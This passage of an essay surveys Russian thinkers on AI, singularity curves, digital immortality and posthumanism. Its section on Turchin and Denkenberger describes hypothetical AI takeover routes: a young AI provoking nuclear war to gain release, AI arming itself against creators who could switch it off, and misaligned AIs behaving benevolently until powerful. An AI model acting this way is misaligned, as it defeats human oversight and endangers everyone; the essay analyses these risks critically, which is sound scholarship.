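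This conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. But the thesis is about which minds can exist, and most of Nazaretyan's evidence is about which minds last. Even if a machine with a murderous goal were bound to fail, it might still be possible to build, and it could kill the people of its time before it failed. To refute the thesis, Nazaretyan needed his claim about memory, but a machine could know about past disasters without caring to avoid them. Gerasimov, the historian who expects AI to succeed humanity, also started from the idea that AI inherits human history, but he concluded that it would inherit the struggle for domination.

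In 2013 Nazaretyan hoped that replacing some of the brain's biology would make people less inclined to seek conflict, because the brain's circuits for fear and anger grow more excitable when unused and drive people to look for it. In 2017 he was less confident, and suspected that minds combining human and machine parts might still need an enemy to hold them together, as human groups do.

### Survivorship and the single actor

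Only survivors can write a history like Nazaretyan's. Suppose that a civilisation has an even chance of getting through each global crisis. The share that gets through six is

(1/2)⁶ = 1 in 64.

Historians in that one civilisation would look back on six crises and six recoveries, and might conclude that restraint always catches up with technical power eventually. Yet their chance of surviving a seventh crisis would still be one in two. Nazaretyan recognised this. He wrote that we can discuss the past only because events on Earth took the favourable turn every time, and that most planets had probably been less lucky. He had once agreed with the astronomer Martin Rees that civilisation had a 50% chance of surviving this century, but by 2017 he thought that estimate too optimistic. The record therefore supports his warning much better than it supports his prediction about machines.

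A single dominant machine raises a different problem because it might not need people. In Nazaretyan's account of history, restraint often grew out of dependence. After the invention of farming, warriors worked out that they gained more by protecting farmers and taking part of the harvest than by killing them. A machine that relied on people to run its power stations would have a similar reason to spare them, but one that could run its own mines and factories would not. A single dominant machine would also have no rivals to fight, so the main cause of collapse in his theory would be missing. It might still ruin its surroundings, like the bacteria in one of his examples that fill a dish and suffocate in their own waste. That risk would give it a reason to conserve resources but not to protect people.

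His cases also include strong groups that destroyed weaker ones and survived. He lists the extermination of the Neanderthals as part of a breakthrough. By his figures, Europe lost 106,000 soldiers in the colonial wars of the nineteenth century, while millions died on the other side. He argues that Europeans suffered for this later, when they ran out of room to expand and fought one another in two world wars. But this happened because Europe contained several armed powers, and a machine without equals would not suffer the same consequences.

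Nazaretyan came close to this problem in his 2014 article, where he wrote that a few individual actions could now end civilisation very quickly. The selection he described had worked on whole societies, usually over centuries, so it cannot weed out a reckless person or machine before the damage is done.

### Panov's crises and Korotayev's curve

Nazaretyan believed that the decisive test would come around the middle of this century. He took the idea of a date from work on the pace of evolution, in particular that of Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist. Panov listed twenty turning points, starting with the origin of life 4 billion years ago and ending with the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. In his scheme, which Dobrolyubov, in *Global Society as Singularity and Point*, sets out, turning point number n falls at

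tₙ = t* − T ÷ αⁿ

Here t* is the date on which the series ends, T is the time from the first event to that date, and α is the factor by which the remaining time shrinks at each step. Panov calculated t* as 2004. With 1991 as turning point 19 and 13 years left, α is about 2.8, so the time remaining after each turning point is a little over a third of what remained after the previous one.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, analysed the same list differently. For each event he took the number of years to the next one and divided one by it, which gives a rate of turning points per year. The curve that fits best is

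y = 1.886 ÷ x^1.01

where y is the rate and x is the number of years left before 2027. Take 1950, when Panov dates the start of the information revolution. Then x = 77 and 77^1.01 ≈ 80.4, so

y = 1.886 ÷ 80.4 ≈ 0.0235,

or one turning point in about 43 years. The next event on the list came 41 years later, in 1991. As x approaches zero the rate grows without limit, so the curve diverges in 2027. Korotayev got almost the same curve, diverging in 2029, from a list that the forecaster Theodore Modis had compiled and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil had made famous.

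The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2001), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether Kurzweil's trends were a game of connect-the-dots with an arbitrary selection of milestones. Such a game could also produce Korotayev's result. If someone picks events so that each is half as far from the end date as the one before, the gap after an event x years from the end is x ÷ 2, and the rate is 2 ÷ x. Korotayev's equation for the Modis list is nearly identical, at 2.054 ÷ x^1.003. People who summarise history tend to choose events in roughly this way because they know the recent past in more detail. They pick a few events per billion years at first, then a few per thousand years, then a few per century.

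Korotayev admits to many complaints about how Panov and Modis chose and dated their events. He was persuaded because they worked independently, from entirely different sources, and produced nearly the same curve. But people working independently can share habits of thought, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Some acceleration is surely real, since life on Earth consisted of microbes for most of its history. The exact date is much less certain. If the event after 1950 were the release of ChatGPT in 2022 instead of the end of Soviet communism, the gap would be 72 years and the point would lie far below the curve.

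In any case Korotayev does not expect an explosion. He compares the curve with one that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, which diverged on Friday, 13 November 2026. In a simplified version,

population = 215 billion ÷ (2027 − year).

This gives 3.8 billion for 1970, close to the true figure of about 3.7 billion, but 215 billion for 2026, when the actual population is a little over 8 billion. Population growth stopped following the curve in the early 1970s. Korotayev concludes that a date of this kind marks an inflection point, around which acceleration gives way to a slowdown. Panov himself later studied the slowing of scientific and technological growth. Modis (2012) also thought a slowdown more likely, pointing out that continued exponential change would require more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century.

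Korotayev was right about population, but his view of technology is harder to defend now. A common explanation for both curves is that more people meant more inventors, whose inventions then supported more people. If machines can do research, slower population growth need not slow technology. The curve can't show whether technology will slow, because it doesn't identify what drives growth. Good's argument proposes a mechanism, machines that build better machines, and researchers can check whether it is operating without relying on prehistoric data.

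### Malinetsky's limits on AI

Georgy Malinetsky, who heads a department for modelling nonlinear processes at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, also uses the population curve, with a divergence date of 2025. Malinetsky, Akhromeeva and Toropygina (2025) call the curve only an approximation, since limiting factors take over as the date approaches. They attribute humanity's unusual growth to its ability to organise large numbers of strangers through language, religion, writing and, most recently, the internet. They expect AI to transform this system and say the results could be disastrous.

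They worry mostly about what people will become. They compare those who lose their work to AI with the plebs of late Rome, who demanded bread and entertainment but would not defend their country. In their view, the World Economic Forum's idea of a Fourth Industrial Revolution would turn culture into an instrument of total social control, reduce most of humanity to a childlike state and end in catastrophe. They want AI to be a helper and not a master, and they want people to clearly define and regulate its powers. One can share their worry about dependence without accepting their account of the forum's intentions.

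In an earlier article, Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov (2020) are closer to Nazaretyan. They describe culture as a system of limits that people accept and then try to observe, and warn that leaving the "last questions" to AI could lead to a global catastrophe. But they also say that nobody can derive "thou shalt not kill" by calculation, because killing is sometimes useful and profitable. If so, a machine could calculate superbly and never arrive at the rule, which is much nearer to Bostrom's position than to Nazaretyan's. They also differ from Nazaretyan on politics. They write that conscience and culture regulate their own civilisation while law regulates the West, whereas he thought that minds attached to a nation, faith or class could not survive their own growing power.

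Other Russian scholars doubt that anyone will impose such limits. In *The Present and Future of Technological Development*, Bondarenko (2024) reports the view of Leonid, Anton and Igor Grinin that restrictions on AI will fail as long as forces such as giant corporations want more powerful systems. Bondarenko, an economist at the Russian Academy of Sciences, agrees that nobody can stop AI under the present economic order. She hopes for a new order in which the need for generative AI would disappear by itself, but doesn't explain how to overcome the interests she says now stand in the way. Nazaretyan's history suggests that powerful societies usually accept new limits after a disaster, as Europeans did after two world wars and Hiroshima. Societies can learn this way only if enough people survive to change their behaviour.

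## Machine immortality and the study of catastrophe in Russia

Nazaretyan asked how a society could survive its own technology. Other Russian writers hoped technology would let individuals survive death, and some of them later began listing the ways it might kill everyone. The two best known are Valentin Turchin and Alexey Turchin, who share a surname but worked on different problems.

### Cybernetic immortality

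Valentin Turchin (1931–2010) was a Soviet physicist and computer scientist who emigrated in the 1970s, after defending the dissident Andrei Sakharov, and later taught at City College in New York. In October 1989 he and Cliff Joslyn, an American systems scientist, wrote *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, which the journal *Kybernetes* printed the following year. Their main concept is the metasystem transition, in which several systems join and a new level of control forms above them, as when cells formed animals and people formed societies. They expected some people to connect their nervous systems next and become "human super-beings".

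They thought this could make people immortal, because a person is a way of organising matter, with many levels of control, and consciousness belongs to the highest level. That organisation might survive a partial or even complete change of material. They also argued that death had lost its purpose. Natural selection tests genes by building bodies, so old bodies have to die to make room for new ones. Culture develops inside brains, which produce new ideas, so destroying a brain is "an evolutionary absurdity". This argument is too hasty, because people who hold power or prestige often resist new ideas, and their deaths may help those ideas spread.

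Fedorov wanted immortality for everyone. Valentin Turchin and Joslyn expected that only a small part of humanity would choose to integrate into super-beings, which would control the universe while everyone else lived on as "human plankton". They insisted that nobody should be forced to join, but the freedom to refuse means little if those who refuse lose all influence over what happens next. They also recognised a conflict between integration and freedom, and hoped to resolve it on the model of the body, where cells still feed and divide. But the body strictly controls cell division, and cells that escape this control can become cancerous, so the analogy offers little freedom to those who integrate.

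A later text, *Cybernetic Immortality*, written with the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, describes one possible route. A computer would work with someone so closely that it could anticipate their every reaction. When the person died, the computer "might carry on as if nothing had happened".

### The 2045 Initiative

Transhumanists in Russia began to organise in the 2000s. Some founded KrioRus, which freezes the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Dmitry Itskov, who had made his money in online media, founded the more ambitious 2045 Initiative in 2011 and held congresses in Moscow in 2012 and New York in 2013. According to Popular Science's *Billionaires* (2012), he also wrote to the 1,266 people on Forbes's list of billionaires, offering them immortality and urging them to fund the research. The Center for Genetics and Society noted that Itskov told people who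 called him a billionaire that he was only a millionaire.

*2045* (Danaylov, 2012) contains the text of the movement's video manifesto, which gives a date for each stage. Several of those dates have passed.

| Date | What the manifesto promised | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2020 | A robot copy of a person, controlled by thought and as popular as a car | No such product, though paralysed people with brain implants can move cursors and robotic arms |
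| 2020 | First trials of android factory workers and household servants | Companies are testing humanoid robots, several years late |
| 2020–2025 | Life support for a separate brain, then a human brain in a robot body | Nobody has done either |
| 2030–2035 | Reverse engineering of the brain, then the first transfer of a personality | Researchers have mapped the connections in a fruit fly's brain |
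| 2040–2050 | Bodies made of nanorobots or holograms, and people who find war unacceptable | Not yet due |

The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and a human brain about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. A map of connections also doesn't show how the cells behave. The first stage looks closest to success, but the Toronto Standard pointed out that paralysed patients could already control a robot through implants when Itskov announced his dates.

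Fortune's *How would you like to invest in immortality* (2013) reports that Itskov compared his project to the American space programme, whose achievements would have seemed impossible in 1939. But engineers in 1939 knew what a rocket to the Moon would have to do, because Tsiolkovsky and others had worked out the equations, whereas nobody knows what a machine would have to copy to transfer a consciousness. The manifesto was also based on the assumption that progress would come from studying the brain, but the largest advances have come from training networks on text. It includes no stage for making such machines safe.

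President Vladimir Putin has since shown interest in living longer, too. In September 2025 a microphone picked up a conversation between him and Xi Jinping about whether people might live to 150 or become immortal (The Week, *The quest for immortality*, 2026).

### Could another material carry a mind?

David Dubrovsky, the philosopher who criticised Ilyenkov's claims about the Zagorsk school, gave the movement its most careful argument. He edited a volume of papers for it in 2013. He had been developing the argument since Soviet times, and it runs roughly as follows:

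1. Information cannot exist without something physical to carry it.
2. Carriers with very different physical properties can hold the same information, as ink and sound can carry the same sentence.
3. Conscious experience is a kind of information, carried at present by activity in the brain.
4. A different material, organised to do the same work, could therefore in principle carry a mind.

The third step is the most doubtful. Someone who thinks experience depends on the chemistry of living cells will reject it, and no test can yet settle the matter.

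Even if all four steps are right, they do not show that a person could become immortal. Suppose technicians scan a woman called Anna and start two machines from the scan. Both machines remember her childhood and say that they are Anna. They cannot both be her, since they are separate individuals who may soon disagree, and neither has a better claim than the other. If the scan left Anna unharmed, she would still expect to die, and destroying her body during the scan would not improve her chances of survival. The problem arises from Dubrovsky's second step, which makes copying possible.

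One reply is to replace the brain gradually, so that a copy never starts up beside the original. Valentin Turchin's computer companion sounds similar, but it would learn to predict a person from outside without taking over any part of the brain. The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave another reply, arguing that what matters is the continuation of memory and character, whether or not the result is strictly the same person. Anyone who accepts this can welcome a copy, though a copy's survival is not what most people mean by living for ever. Itskov's plan for 2025 would have avoided the problem by moving the living brain itself, but the transfer planned for 2035 would raise it.

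### Alexey Turchin's classification of catastrophes

Alexey Turchin, born in Moscow in 1973, studied physics and art history and has been active in the Russian transhumanist movement since 2007, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Alexei Turchin*. He ranks the routes to personal immortality as Plans A to D: defeating ageing, freezing the dead, making digital copies, and relying on the existence of other universes.

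Alexey Turchin plans for humanity's survival in the same way. In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), Plan A is to prevent a catastrophe and Plan B is to survive it, for example in refuges or space colonies. Plan C is to leave records, perhaps on the Moon, from which a later civilisation might revive human beings. Turchin concedes that all versions of Plan A lead to almost the same result, a worldwide control system that combines AI with mass surveillance. He also recognises that it is circular to use AI, which he considers the greatest risk, as the best protection against the others.

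His main collaborator is David Denkenberger, an American engineer who studies how to feed people after a disaster. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, they complain that public debate swings between unemployment and the paperclip machine. They count several dozen ways in which AI could end civilisation or kill everyone, and sort them by the AI's level of power and by who or what is responsible. The three levels are:

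- Narrow AI, which may be superhuman at particular tasks but cannot improve itself. A ransomware program might lock people's files, collect payments and use the money to hire programmers to make it more powerful.
- Young AI, which is slightly more capable than people and has begun to improve itself, but which its owners or rivals could still stop. It might provoke a nuclear war so that its operators would release it to help them fight.
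- Mature AI, which has taken over the world. If its makers had told it to increase happiness and to measure happiness by smiles, it might cover the universe with printed smiles.

The young AI stage is their own addition. They argue that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and a benevolent one would act almost identically at this stage, since both would be trying to survive and neither would yet have the resources to pursue its final goal. Good behaviour would then be weak evidence that a machine was benevolent, as with Bostrom's pi-calculating machine.

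The language models of 2026 do not fit these levels well. They work in too many fields to count as narrow, and they write much of the code used to build their successors, but people still direct that work. Turchin and Denkenberger expected general ability and independent self-improvement to arrive more or less together. Lem's story about the tooth medicine is also hard to place in their levels. They discuss it under young AI, as a danger from a machine that has not yet escaped, but Lem's regulator never tries to escape and could do the same harm at any level of power.

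### Why an AI might arm itself

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that weapons should be added to Bostrom's list of means that almost any agent would seek. They reason that an AI whose goals cover the whole Earth will come into conflict with anyone who wants something different, and so will need some way to defeat them. Its opponents would be states, other teams building AI, any AIs those teams have already built, and its own creators, who can switch it off. A benevolent AI would also need this ability, since it could not protect people everywhere without power everywhere. They compare such an AI to Soviet communism, which set out to improve workers' lives and ended up with a nuclear arsenal.

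An AI with a long lead might disarm its rivals gently, but they doubt that the first one would have much of a lead. They suppose that a hundred teams will succeed at even intervals over two years, so that the average gap is

730 days ÷ 100 ≈ 7 days.

A one-week lead may be too short for the first AI to become superintelligent. It would have to act quickly, before it was very clever, so it would probably choose crude and violent methods. The one-week estimate is unreliable, because the hundredth team has far less money and computing power than the first, and successes are unlikely to come at even intervals. But recent experience supports the doubt that any team would have a long lead, since several companies now release models of similar ability within months of one another.

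The most original part of the argument is that an AI that cooperates with its owners should win out over one that rebels early. The rebellious AI has to fight its owners while trying to improve itself, whereas the cooperative one has their protection and help. Armies are the owners most interested in winning, so on this account a military AI would most likely obey orders, at least until it is very powerful.

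The chapter defines militarisation broadly, as making instruments that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, so blackmail and hacking count as well as missiles. Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who edited the volume, and a co-author had argued that an AI would avoid building visible armies and would instead seize existing weapons or make very small ones. The broad definition answers this objection, but it also makes the chapter's conclusion less surprising. The chapter's argument does not apply to an AI with limited goals. Turchin and Denkenberger say such an AI would probably have little effect on world events, but Lem's regulator, which governed a single country, could have done a lot of harm.

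They also quote Lem's novel *The Investigation* (1959), in which a character predicts that both sides in the Cold War will hand strategy to ever larger computers. Each computer would first ask to be made bigger. A parliament that stopped to debate its computer's requests would give the enemy the lead, so parliaments would lose their say.

### Four kinds of global solution

In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger call alignment a local solution because, if many groups can build AI, making one system safe does not protect anyone from the others. A global solution has to cover every AI on Earth, and they sort the proposals by how many advanced AIs would exist under each.

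Under a no-AI approach, governments would ban the technology or destroy the means of making it. The paper concludes that this would be "immoral and ineffective", yet earlier it counts a world with an enforced ban as an acceptable outcome. The objection seems to be that the methods include nuclear strikes on laboratories and deliberate small disasters, and that governments probably could not enforce a peaceful ban.

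One proposal is for the first powerful AI to stop anyone from building another. Goertzel's version, the "AI Nanny", would be a limited system that keeps order while researchers work out how to build something better. But a country that learned of such a project would expect an attack and might strike first.

If there were many AIs, they would police one another, much as the immune system stops a single cell from growing without limit. This requires many independent teams, but the paper cites work by Bostrom which found that more teams make an AI race more dangerous. A balance of power also gives little protection against an AI that can release a deadly virus before the others notice.

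The last group places humans inside the AI, for example by uploading a person's mind to run at high speed as an "AI king". This idea combines Alexey Turchin's interest in immortality with his work on safety. He and Denkenberger say that alignment would no longer be a problem, because there would be only one agent and nobody else to align it with. That is true for the king, but his subjects would be ruled by an immortal whom they could not remove. In their catalogue of catastrophes, Turchin and Denkenberger also warn that uploaded people might have altered values, or no experiences at all.

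### A colour for AI

Astronomers use the Torino scale to tell the public how dangerous an asteroid is. *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) adapts it to every kind of global catastrophe.

| Colour | Chance of human extinction in 100 years | Example | Matching response |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becoming a red giant | None |
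| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Asteroid impact | Minor incentives |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Supervolcano | Major public programmes |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Full-scale nuclear war | An effort like the Manhattan Project |
| Red | 10–100% | Uncontrolled AI | Rationing and strict state controls |
| Purple | Imminent | A world war about to begin | An economy on a war footing |

AI is the only individual risk they mark red, though they also give that colour to all the risks combined. In a second chart, they put the chance of a catastrophe from non-aligned AI this century at 1–10%, which would normally be orange. But they allow experts to raise a colour for severity, and they think AI could destroy all life on Earth and perhaps young civilisations elsewhere.

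In a post for an English-language forum, they explain that when the probability is unknown, the colour should show how much prevention is needed. This is close to circular, because deciding how much prevention is needed requires some idea of how large the risk is. When a reader asked about global warming, the reply was that a global catastrophe should be more like a single event, since otherwise cancer would count as one. By that standard, AI systems that gradually took over human work and government would be hard to place on the scale, although the two authors include such cases in their catalogue.

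The scale also relies on people responding to a ranking of extinction risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) instead recommends talking about everyday harms to build public support for regulation.

### What has changed since

Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that AI would become a purple risk if people could be sure that strong AI would arrive within a hundred years and would probably turn out badly. The first condition now looks nearly met, but researchers still disagree sharply about the second. They also thought that Google might be one or two years ahead of its competitors, a lead it no longer has. Few people, they noted, argued for a global ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and tens of thousands of people signed it.

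Alexey Turchin has since returned to digital immortality. In 2024 he and Roman Sitelew described "sideloading", in which someone writes a book-length description of their memories, opinions and habits, gives it to a language model, and corrects the model until it answers as they would. This is much cheaper than scanning a brain, and close to the computer companion that Valentin Turchin and his colleagues imagined in the 1990s. It also faces the same objection, that the model is not the person, since the two can talk to each other.

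### Imported and regional ideas

Most of the framework comes from English-language work. Alexey Turchin and Denkenberger take their baseline scenario from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and Turchin credits Bostrom with the idea that preventing existential risks should be humanity's first priority. Turchin translated papers by both men into Russian before the Russian edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2016. In 2018 Russian readers paid for a printed translation of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan novel, which he wrote partly to draw mathematicians to AI safety. These translations show that Russian readers wanted the English-language argument, but they don't show that those readers changed it.

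Studying extinction while hoping to live forever is not distinctively Russian either. Alexey Turchin says that the idea of existential risk came out of transhumanism, and the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes digital and cybernetic immortality as a concern of many technology companies.

Yampolskiy belongs to the region only by birth. He comes from Riga, in what was then Soviet Latvia, but he earned his doctorate in the United States and teaches in Kentucky. His work on AI safety addresses the same debates as his American colleagues' work.

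The regional elements in Alexey Turchin's work come mostly from books and memories. The catalogue of catastrophes cites three works by Lem and takes the idea of an AI that does people some incomprehensible good against their will from the Soviet novelists Arkady and Boris Strugatsky. The paper on the colour scale once calls the Cuban missile crisis the "Caribbean crisis", its usual name in Russian. Lem and the Cold War may help explain why Turchin and Denkenberger pay more attention than Bostrom did to a long standoff between two armed AIs, though they also draw on American nuclear strategists. But the catalogue cites nothing by Fedorov, Vernadsky, Nazaretyan or Valentin Turchin.

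Valentin Turchin's ideas had more obvious influence in America. *What Is Cosmism?* records that Goertzel dedicated his *Cosmist Manifesto* to him. Alexey Turchin later adopted the idea of an AI Nanny from Goertzel.

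## Russian religious and conservative objections to the posthuman

Several Russian writers feared that people would cease to be human even if no machine killed them. One of them, the Nizhny Novgorod philosopher Vladimir Kutyrev, quoted the 2045 Initiative's promise of bodies that could do without oxygen and asked what it had to do with human beings.

These writers differ in standing. Kutyrev and Sergey Horujy were scholars. Patriarch Kirill leads the Russian Orthodox Church and supports the war in Ukraine. Alexander Prokhanov and Alexander Dugin are political ideologues, whose remarks on technology are part of a nationalist programme.

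### Kutyrev on life without labour

Kutyrev (2017) attacked the promise of abundance without work in an article on what will happen to people if they give their labour to machines. He started from the Marxist idea that labour created human beings, whose bodies, minds and societies developed as they worked together using tools. If machines took over physical work, later thinking and finally the choice of goals, people would at first remain as consumers, or "parasites". He did not expect them to spend their free time creating things, because he thought people who need not provide for themselves have no goal. Eventually, having lost their place as workers, people would become material for the technical system and merge with it.

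This is too pessimistic about leisure. Tolstoy inherited an estate and Darwin never needed a salary, but neither lacked a goal. Kutyrev's account of how the change would come is more persuasive. The philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev had predicted a terrible struggle between the person and technical civilisation, and Kutyrev thought that Berdyaev's only mistake was to expect a struggle. Suppose people hand over 5% of their remaining decisions every year. No single year looks like a surrender, but after thirty years they make only

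0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

of the decisions they used to make.

Kutyrev called his position anthropoconservatism. He wanted technology to change no faster than people can adapt, and his slogan for this called three times for backwardness, with a pun on the Russian word for staying. He thought that if artificial minds proved unavoidable, people should keep calling them an evil and live beside them without merging with them. An obvious difficulty with his position is that a country that chose backwardness would have to live beside countries that had not.

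Yury Reznik, of the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, raised a different point with Kutyrev in a published conversation (Kutyrev and Reznik 2021, *Человек-PRO*). Reznik rejects merging with machines but favours gentle improvement of the body and an expanded consciousness. Kutyrev used "the Other" for whatever is replacing human beings. Reznik asked why the Other had to be artificial, when it might be something people have not yet discovered in themselves, and whether Kutyrev had thought of distinguishing the two. Kutyrev answered that he had not, because at present the Other was primarily technology. But without that distinction, he cannot tell whether people are developing or being replaced.

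### Horujy's test

Horujy (1941–2020), a mathematical physicist, did try to draw such a line. He based his "synergic anthropology" on hesychasm, the Orthodox tradition of contemplative prayer, in which people seek to unite all their energies with God's. From this he derived a general account of human beings as creatures that open themselves to what lies beyond them.

In *Проблема Постчеловека* ("The Problem of the Posthuman"), Horujy (2008) describes three possible successors to humans: the Cyborg, which is part machine; the Mutant, which has heavily altered genes; and the Clone, which is a genetic copy. He argues that whether someone is still human depends on what has happened to their consciousness, emotions and contact with others, and above all on whether they can still open up to another, rather than on the technology itself. In his view, a person with a heart shunt is plainly still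 human, but a person with an alarm clock in place of half the brain, kept alive by nanotechnology, would not be.

That opening happens mainly in personal contact, so Horujy gives special importance to the face. If applied strictly, this would be a bad test of humanity, because Alexander Suvorov and his deaf-blind classmates at Zagorsk could not see anyone's face, and nobody should doubt that they were human. They talked largely by touch, and Horujy asks whether the hand might matter in the same way. He suggests drawing up a list of such features before anyone redesigns the body.

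Horujy's case against cloning is weaker. The American political theorist Francis Fukuyama had called for a ban, partly because cloning is an unnatural way to reproduce. Horujy thought the deeper reason for a ban was that a double destroys a person's sense of being unique. But identical twins are genetic copies of each other, yet grow up as distinct people.

Horujy did not oppose technology, but he thought it should supply means and never set goals. He cited the Greek Church Fathers' distinction between use and abuse. He worried that people were choosing their technologies by the standards of mass consumption. He dismissed the quarrel between transhumanists and bioconservatives, who oppose altering human biology, as a carnival match between two equally narrow teams.

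### The Church on will and choice

On 26 November 2026 the World Russian People's Council, a forum of clergy, officials and public figures chaired by the Patriarch, unanimously adopted a declaration, which Radonezh's *Соборное слово XXVIII Всемирного русского народного собора* (2026) prints in full. The council said that the evolution of AI was slipping out of control. It considered the risk that a person will "lose himself" by trusting machines with decisions and personal choices a more serious problem. It called for international measures to reduce the dangers, but considered the step each individual takes to be decisive. In the same declaration it praised Russia's soldiers in Ukraine and described Russia as an ark for people who want to keep traditional morality.

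Kirill's speech that day came closer to the English-language account. According to Vesti, a state news outlet, he said that scientists had serious reasons to fear losing control, and mentioned the view that AI might decide people were a "superfluous link" in the chain of production. Kommersant reported that he called AI more powerful than nuclear energy. In remarks quoted by Govorit Moskva, he said that people can keep AI under control only through will and morality, and that only faith in God gives them a chance of preserving these in a world of unlimited consumption.

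The claim about faith is hard to accept, because unbelievers also keep promises and resist temptation. A strong will also would not stop a machine that no longer needed anyone's permission to act. A strong will would help more against another danger Kirill had described, that AI can find and exploit a mass audience's weak points (Vedomosti, 20 November 2026), because people who want less are harder to manipulate.

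The Church has moved further towards a formal position on gene therapy than on AI. In July 2026 its Holy Synod adopted a document on gene therapy, for later review by the Bishops' Council, according to OrthoChristian's *Russian Synod adopts document on gene therapy and genetic diagnostics* (2026). The November statements on AI were a speech and a forum's declaration. Concern about AI extends beyond Orthodoxy. Pope Leo XIV made it the centre of his first encyclical, as the Ukrainian site InternetUA noted.

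### Is there a fixed nature to lose?

Kutyrev, Horujy and the Patriarch would disagree about much, but one can reconstruct a common argument:

1. People have some capacity that makes them human. For Kutyrev it is labour, for Horujy openness to God and other people, and for the Patriarch will and morality.
2. They keep this capacity only by using it.
3. Machines increasingly let them stop using it, or replace the parts of body and mind on which it depends.
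4. People will accept each step because it makes life easier.
5. Beings who had lost the capacity would no longer be human, and this would be a disaster even if they were content.

The second premise is plausible for individuals, who lose skills they stop practising, but less certain for the species. Children could learn what their parents had forgotten, unless by then nobody could teach them or someone had altered their genes.

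The first premise seems to require a fixed human nature. Kutyrev defended this idea by citing Spinoza, who in his paraphrase held that every being, whether a stone, a tiger or a human, wants and ought to remain what it is. Even if everything does strive to remain itself, it does not follow that it ought to. The principle also conflicts with Kutyrev's own theory that labour turned apes into people, since it implies that the apes ought to have remained apes.

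Horujy rejected the idea of a fixed human nature, writing that human beings have never been unchanging and never will be while they live. Christians who hope for a transformed body and union with God can hardly disagree, so they can object only to where a particular change leads.

Defenders of the argument don't need to assume a fixed human nature if they speak instead of capacities worth keeping. They then have to show why losing each capacity would be bad, and can no longer settle the matter by calling something inhuman. This is an improvement, because defining humanity by labour or will would exclude infants and some severely disabled people.

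Russian academics disagree about these objections. Gubanov and Cheremnykh (2025) argue that bioconservatives have no sound basis for rejecting changes to human nature. Khrapov and Skorodumova (2026), in *Социокультурные риски цифровой эпохи* ("Sociocultural Risks of the Digital Age"), maintain that human spirituality is unique and that no machine can reproduce it, and attribute this view to most Russian researchers. As an example of human unpredictability, they cite the Go champion Lee Sedol, who beat the program AlphaGo with an unexpected move. Lee won that game but lost the other four. Even if machines cannot reproduce a human capacity, people can still lose it.

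### Cosmism as a national alternative

Unlike Kutyrev, who wanted to slow technology down, the Izborsky Club wants Russia to have more of it. The club is a circle of about fifty conservative academics, politicians, clerics and former officers. It dates from 2012 and receives some funding from the presidential administration, according to an article in The Conversation. Its president, Prokhanov, is a novelist who edits the far-right newspaper *Zavtra*.

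In November 2020 the club devoted an issue of its journal to contrasting cosmism with transhumanism. Its writers presented transhumanism as a Western project to free the individual from human limits by merging with machines, and cosmism as a Russian project to spiritualise all humanity, guided by the biblical promise of resurrection. This view of cosmism let them combine Orthodox values with Soviet rockets and heavy industry in what they called "technocratic traditionalism". Prokhanov spoke of "Cosmism-Leninism". Vladimir Rubanov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, had already proposed cosmism as a basis for national identity in 1994.

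The contrast does not hold up well. Russia has its own transhumanists, and Fedorov addressed his common task to everyone. Horujy, who knew the Orthodox tradition far better than the club's publicists, thought the common task was closer in substance to secular, technocratic culture than to Christian practice. The club objects to the liberal individualism it associates with the West rather than to enhancement as such, since it promotes research on improving human capacities. It also stretches the word "transhumanism" to cover feminism and sustainable development.

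A similar contrast appears in academic journals. Ableev and Kuzminskaya (2026), of the presidential academy that trains Russian officials, call transhumanism a dead end and offer the cosmists as one alternative. *Existential Security in Technogenic Culture* (Baeva 2025), by a philosopher in Astrakhan, widens "existential" threats to include damage to the inner self, and lists the confrontation between "Russian civilization and the Collective West" among the challenges. Some of the political vocabulary in these papers resembles the club's.

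Dugin calls AI a "colonial network" that subjects other societies to Western meanings and goals, and describes Russian systems as copies of ChatGPT with a few restrictions added to please the authorities. He thinks that Russians have been "thinking with a mind that is not our own" for three hundred years, and that Russia therefore cannot build its own AI until it has recovered a Russian identity.

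Models do absorb assumptions from their training data, and the values they carry have since become a matter of Russian state policy. But Dugin's argument undermines itself, because if Russians can think only with a borrowed mind, they have no mind of their own with which to find their identity. His fear also differs from Kutyrev's. Kutyrev dreaded a machine that did everyone's thinking, whereas such a machine would satisfy Dugin's demand for sovereignty if it were thoroughly Russian.

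### Digital humanism and new humanism

Other Moscow philosophers defend the human being without appealing to religion or national destiny. Vladislav Lektorsky, of the Institute of Philosophy, criticises three versions of transhumanism in *Гуманизм против трансгуманизма* ("Humanism against Transhumanism", 2025). His colleague Maria Frolova uses the term "new humanism" for preserving the human amid global dangers (Frolova 2025, *New humanism*) and cites the Soviet philosopher Ivan Frolov.

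The term "digital humanism" comes from a 2019 conference in Vienna. Anna Belobragina, a postgraduate at the National Research University of Electronic Technology in Moscow, acknowledges in *Цифровой гуманизм* (2025) that only a few Russian authors use it. Supporters of digital humanism hold that people are not machines and that machines are not like people. They say AI has only "weak autonomy", meaning that it can choose means but not its final goals, and conclude that responsibility must stay with people.

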